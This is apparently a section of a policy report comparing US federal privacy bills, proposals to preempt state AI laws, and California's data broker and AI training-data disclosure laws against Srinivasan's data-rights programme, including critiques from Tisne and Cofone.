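Since 2022, federal privacy bills have moved away from Srinivasan's demands for public oversight of algorithms and rights that people can enforce. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) and the SECURE Data Act would all let people see, correct, delete and move their data. All three combine opt-in consent for sensitive data with an opt-out for most other data. But *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, shows that only the ADPPA kept a duty to assess algorithms that might seriously harm consumers. The ADPPA and APRA would also have let people sue in some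 circumstances, while the SECURE Data Act would not. ITIF welcomes these changes because it thinks audits and lawsuits are costly and discourage new products.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, so they will write the next bill. They won by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The SECURE Data Act will lapse in January if the outgoing Congress does not pass it. However, Marwick reports that Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need in each chamber to override him. She expects many reforms to have a better chance in the states.

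### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

States could lose some of their freedom to legislate if Congress or the president overrides their AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Three proposals followed in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft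 in September combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft that would override some state laws, including California's AI transparency law, SB 53. After criticism, the company said it would revise that part, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

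None of the three had become law by early December. They matter to Srinivasan because he has been working on AI rights with state legislators. The federal drafts concentrate on disasters. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could block a model only if it seemed likely to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do $1 billion in damage, very soon. A court program that overstates the risk posed by Black defendants would never meet that test. The House draft might still let states regulate how police and courts use such a program, since it concerns the development of models. But a state law that gave communities a say in how companies build models would be an obvious target for federal preemption.

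### Does a say in design set Srinivasan apart?

Like Srinivasan, other Americans have proposed involving outsiders before a product is finished. Nelson and Lander blamed some of AI's failures on a lack of "diverse perspectives around the table", and wanted people there who could stop products that nobody can fix. The Blueprint calls for developers to consult diverse communities. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill from Wyden and other Democrats in Congress, named participatory design as one way for companies to consult the groups their systems affect.

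Consultation still leaves the decision with the company. Likewise, a police department could consult residents about a new prediction program, find that they all oppose it, and switch it on anyway. Srinivasan says that affected people "must have power" over the design, which would let those residents stop or change the program. Data unions would also have power, but they would use it to bargain over pay and the terms on which companies use data. Of these proposals, only Srinivasan's includes shared authority over design, which he combines with payment and public governance of algorithms. He has done less to turn this demand into rules than his others, so a legislator who liked the idea would probably end up copying the consultation duty from Wyden's bill.

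| Proposal | Ownership | Transparency | Consent | Say in design | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan (2019 onwards) | Data is "ours"; companies pay for its use | Disclosure, audits and public governance of algorithms | Informed; probably opt-in | Shared power for affected people | Mostly unspecified; antitrust and utility-style regulation |
| Obama (2012) | No | Clear explanation of data practices | Choices suited to the context | No; advocates help write codes of conduct | FTC, through codes and a proposed law |
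| Khanna (2018) | "Your data", but no payment | Plain-language access to one's data | Opt-in | No | Legal responsibility for poor security; otherwise left to Congress |
| Seventeen groups | No | Basis of automated decisions | Informed and revocable; no penalty for refusing | No | New agency, state attorneys general, private lawsuits |
| Yang (2020) | Yes, with a share of earnings | Right to know what companies hold | Sharing by choice, for payment | No | Proposed law; collective bargaining |
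| Posner, Weyl and Lanier | Payment for data as labour | Records of where data came from (Lanier) | Through bargaining | No; unions negotiate terms | Data unions and strikes |
| Blueprint (2022) | No | Notice and explanation | Meaningful consent and limits on collection | Consultation | None |
| ADPPA (2022) | No | Privacy policies and algorithm assessments | Opt-in for sensitive data, opt-out for most other data | No | FTC, states, limited private lawsuits |
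| SECURE Data Act (2026) | No | General notice | Opt-in for sensitive data, opt-out for most other data | No | FTC and state attorneys general |

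## Whether ownership, consent and disclosure would give people control

Srinivasan's programme and most of its rivals are based on the idea that rights over their own data will give people some power over what companies do with it. Several critics who dislike the data business as much as he does disagree, particularly about ownership.

### Owning data that companies can guess

Tisne points out in *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights* that one person's records are of little use to an insurer until it analyses them alongside those of thousands of similar people. The insurer can then give everyone a label such as "heavy smoker with a drink habit". Owning the records would not make the label accurate, or stop the insurer from applying it to people who never shared anything.

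In an invented example, a hundred people of about the same age live in one town, and an insurer pays 90 of them $20 each for their medical records. The other ten refuse, but the insurer knows from public records where all hundred live. Of the 90 sellers, 40 live near an old factory, and 32 of those (80%) have lung disease. Only five of the 50 who live elsewhere (10%) have it. Five of the ten refusers live near the factory, so the insurer treats them as ill and the other five as healthy. If the refusers resemble the sellers, it will classify eight or nine of the ten correctly.

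The people who refused receive nothing, and they have no property claim because the insurer never used a record they owned. On average, the insurer will also charge one of the five near the factory extra for a disease she does not have. Refusing doesn't give them much bargaining power either, since the insurer has little reason to pay for information it can already guess.

Srinivasan's best answer is the "democratic control over data" that he and Jacobi demanded in 2026. Applying it to this case is a reconstruction, but the town or the state could forbid insurers to set prices by inferred illness, which would protect the ten without their owning any data. Tisne's *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy* argues that data needs collective protection because its value lies in the inferences and the harm is shared. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, Tisne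 compares the loss of privacy to small greenhouse gas emissions, which each do almost no harm but together do a great deal.

However, the 90 people who were happy to sell could outvote the refusers. Collective governance therefore needs limits that a majority cannot remove, and the rights that Tisne proposes in place of ownership could serve as those limits. They would protect people from unreasonable surveillance, secret manipulation of their behaviour, and unfair discrimination based on data. The protection from discrimination would cover the refusers, though a court would still have to decide whether charging more for a probable illness is unfair or a normal part of insurance.

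Law professor Ignacio Cofone's objection would apply even if companies could infer nothing. In *Beyond Data Ownership* (2021), he argues that ownership proposals, including Yang's and Posner and Weyl's, are really about how data is transferred. Under a property rule, a company needs a person's consent and pays the price they agree on. Under a liability rule, it can act without consent but must pay compensation set by a court for any harm, as a polluting factory does. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer altogether, as with the sale of kidneys. Giving people ownership of their data amounts to relying on the property rule alone.

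That leaves people exposed after the sale. Cofone calls this moral hazard, meaning that a company takes more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a dating app has paid a man for his data. It saves money by encrypting the data cheaply and makes money by passing it on, but he suffers if his HIV status leaks. Even if he had demanded $500 instead of $20 to cover the risk, the app would gain nothing by being careful once it had paid him. Cofone's real example is Grindr, whose users had accepted a policy that let it share sensitive data with third parties. In January 2021 Grindr faced a Norwegian fine of a tenth of its global turnover because the regulator thought that accepting a take-it-or-leave-it policy was not adequate consent.

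Cofone would keep consent but let people sue for harm regardless of what they had agreed to. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, because people can do almost nothing to prevent harm once a company has their data. Liability would also cover harm from inferences, since the court would consider the harm and not whose data the company used. He also wants stronger limits on using collected data for new purposes.

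Srinivasan could accept nearly all of this, since his paper with Ghosh already goes beyond property. In *Privacy as Property?*, Solove considers a compromise in which companies would own data subject to conditions, much as the owner of a historic building must preserve its character. But he thinks the law would need many such conditions to protect people reasonably well. Those conditions would then provide the protection, and ownership would add little except a claim to payment.

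The payment would probably be small. In the last quarter of 2023, the final one for which Meta published Facebook's revenue per user by region, Facebook earned $68.44 from each user in the United States and Canada, or about $274 a year at that rate. If a law gave users a tenth of that, each would receive about $27 a year, or a little over $2 a month. Even the full $274 is only about a quarter of one month's payment under Yang's Freedom Dividend. The total could grow, since people use several platforms and AI companies may come to earn more from each person. But for now, data compensation looks more like a matter of fairness than a source of income or power.

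### Consent and the work of refusing

People who click "accept" cannot know what their data will reveal once a company combines it with other data. Cofone cites research in which simpler privacy notices did not make people more aware of what companies do, so better explanations may not help much. Many people also cannot do without an email account or a phone, so a right they can waive with a click may change little. According to *Privacy's Rights Trap*, individual rights also shift the work of regulation onto people, most of whom cannot do it.

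California's experience offers evidence of how heavy that burden is. Its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, lets residents see, correct and delete data about them, stop companies from selling or sharing it, and limit the use of sensitive data. These rights apply to data brokers, which sell data about people they have no direct relationship with.

In late 2025, van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues tried to use two of these rights with every registered broker they could reach. Using two invented identities, they sent 322 requests to delete data and 358 to opt out of its sale. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that the deletion requests took about 25 hours to submit and the opt-outs about 20, even though computer science students did the work. Seventy per cent of the brokers never told them the result of the deletion request, although the law requires it. At least 22% asked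 for proof of identity before processing an opt-out, which the law forbids, and three started sending marketing emails to the invented people. The study can't show how many brokers would have deleted a real person's data, and some that never reported a result may have considered their automatic confirmation page a response.

Gueorguieva, King and colleagues found similar obstacles when they inspected the request pages of a sample of 250 of the 522 brokers then registered (*Privacy Without Remedy*, 2026). They estimate that 43% of brokers gave people no way to use all six of their rights, and that 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder, such as making people fill in the same form several times. One opt-out required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row. CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, had rules on "reducing friction" on its November agenda (*Meeting Notice & Agenda*, 2026).

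The brokers' own figures make it difficult to tell how many people use these rights. Van Kempen and colleagues add up about 58 million deletion requests and 99 million opt-outs for 2024. Cuebiq, a location data company, alone reported 26 million deletion requests, and it told Bloomberg Government for *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) that its figure included requests passed on by its partners. Of roughly 570 brokers, 145 reported no requests and another 130 reported fewer than 100.

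California has since removed most of the work of requesting deletion. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, the regulator opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026. Residents can send one request to more than 600 data brokers in less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Since August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete matching data, including what they have inferred about the person. By late November, more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP, averaging over 200 deletions each, as Smalley reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026).

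That is about twice as many users as in May, but only around 1.5% of the state's 39 million people, despite a publicity campaign that cost nearly $8 million. Jason Bier, the chief privacy officer of the broker Adstra, told Bloomberg Government that regulators misjudge what consumers want. Another possible explanation is that most people have never heard of data brokers, and the usage figures don't show which is right. Either way, the brokers keep their data on nearly everybody. In the invented town, the insurer could still guess most of the illnesses of the 10% who refused, so refusals by 1.5% are unlikely to prevent such guesses.

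Brokers report deletions to the regulator themselves, and Tobin (2026), in *What the Count Counts*, explains that a broker can record a deletion while keeping exempt data and anything it collected directly from its own customers. The exception for customer data matters for Srinivasan because he writes mostly about the data that Google and Facebook gather from their own users. There is some reason to doubt the brokers' reports, since 2.5% of the brokers that van Kempen and colleagues contacted claimed to have deleted data about a man who did not exist. Independent audits begin in 2028.

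Srinivasan's best reply, again a reconstruction, is that low use is a reason for a stricter default. Under an opt-in rule, the 98% of Californians who have not used DROP would start out protected. This reply works well for brokers, because they provide those people no service that they could withhold from anyone who refuses. It is weaker for Facebook, which does have a service to withhold, unless the law also included the ban on "take it or leave it" terms that the seventeen consumer and civil rights groups proposed.

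### What disclosure can tell one person

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the state's residents to post a "high-level summary" of the training data that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include where the data came from, when the company collected it, whether it is still collecting, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information.

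A woman who once wrote about her divorce on an internet forum could learn from such a summary that a chatbot's developer had used personal information from public websites. But she would not learn whether her post was included, and the summary would not help her remove it, so it would give her almost no control. Journalists, researchers and regulators can do more with the summary, so disclosure may make companies more accountable. The Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, expects the disclosures to help people identify copyright problems, bias and market concentration.

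Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging even this modest duty in court. It sued in December 2025 over what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains.

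xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, California's attorney general told the court that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts they can use to choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the filing). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision before the end of the year. If xAI wins on First Amendment grounds, it would hurt Srinivasan's proposal, since a law that made companies explain what data they collect and why would face the same argument.

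Detailed disclosure can also favour large companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this objection in 2025 to AB 412, a California bill that would make AI developers document copyrighted works in their training data and answer questions from the owners. EFF argued that the largest companies could afford the work and the legal risk while start-ups could not, so the bill would help entrench the companies it was meant to restrain. AB 412 concerns copyright, not privacy, and tracing individual works costs far more than writing a summary on twelve topics. But Srinivasan wants audits of algorithms as well as disclosure, and an audit could cost a small company about as much as AB 412 would. He has not spelled this out, but he could reasonably answer that the duty should apply to large platforms and to systems used by courts and police. The antitrust enforcement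 he demands would also somewhat reduce the advantage of size.

### Regulators and lawsuits

Except after data breaches, California mostly relies on its regulator to enforce these rights. The regulator can fine brokers $200 a day for each deletion request they ignore, and Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that leaving 5,000 people's data undeleted for 45 days could cost $45 million. According to Paul, Weiss (2026), the regulator had brought more than a dozen actions against brokers before August 2026, when it concluded its first case under both the CCPA and the Delete Act. It also fined Ford $375,703 for demanding too much proof of identity from people who wanted to opt out.

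Fines this large make it hard to argue that only private lawsuits can deter companies. Still, only 9% of the brokers that Gueorguieva and colleagues checked in 2025 had published all the request figures the law requires. Brokers have also put incorrect information in the state's registry, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). One agency has to choose which of these violations to pursue, and its fines do not compensate the people whose data a broker kept.

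Supporters of private lawsuits disagree about what should entitle someone to sue. Illinois lets people sue over a violation of its biometric privacy law even if the violation caused them no further harm, and the seventeen groups want a similar rule for the whole country. Cofone would require harm, because a company liable only for breaking rules can ignore any damage the rules allow. Jane Bambauer, a legal scholar, thinks this disagreement helps explain why federal privacy bills keep failing. If privacy is like property, losing control of data is an injury in itself, whereas under personal injury law the injury is the damage that follows.

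Industry has a good case against letting people sue over violations without showing any loss. If a company with a million users words a notice badly and each user can claim $100, it could owe $100 million, and it might settle even if it had a strong defence. A start-up facing that risk might never launch its product. Businesses also buy brokers' data to detect fraud and verify identities, so shrinking the supply has drawbacks for the public. Project DisCo, a technology industry blog, argued in 2019 that data ownership would be costly, impractical and ineffective at protecting privacy. The industry and critics like Tisne both oppose data ownership, though they want very different things in its place.

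Requiring people to show harm before they can sue would address much of the industry's complaint, because a badly worded notice that hurt nobody would cost the company little. But harm is hard to prove, since someone whose identity is stolen may never find out which of several companies leaked the data. Cofone replies that courts can still assess harm afterwards more easily than consumers can predict it, and that companies have less reason to fear a right to sue if hardly anyone would manage to use it.

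Srinivasan has said so little about enforcement that he could adopt Cofone's combination of a regulator and lawsuits for harm. But it would not cover the damage to democracy that Srinivasan sees in the Cambridge Analytica affair, because, as Cofone points out, nobody can assemble a group of plaintiffs for that kind of damage. To prevent it, a legislature would have to ban particular uses of data, even when the people the data came from had consented.
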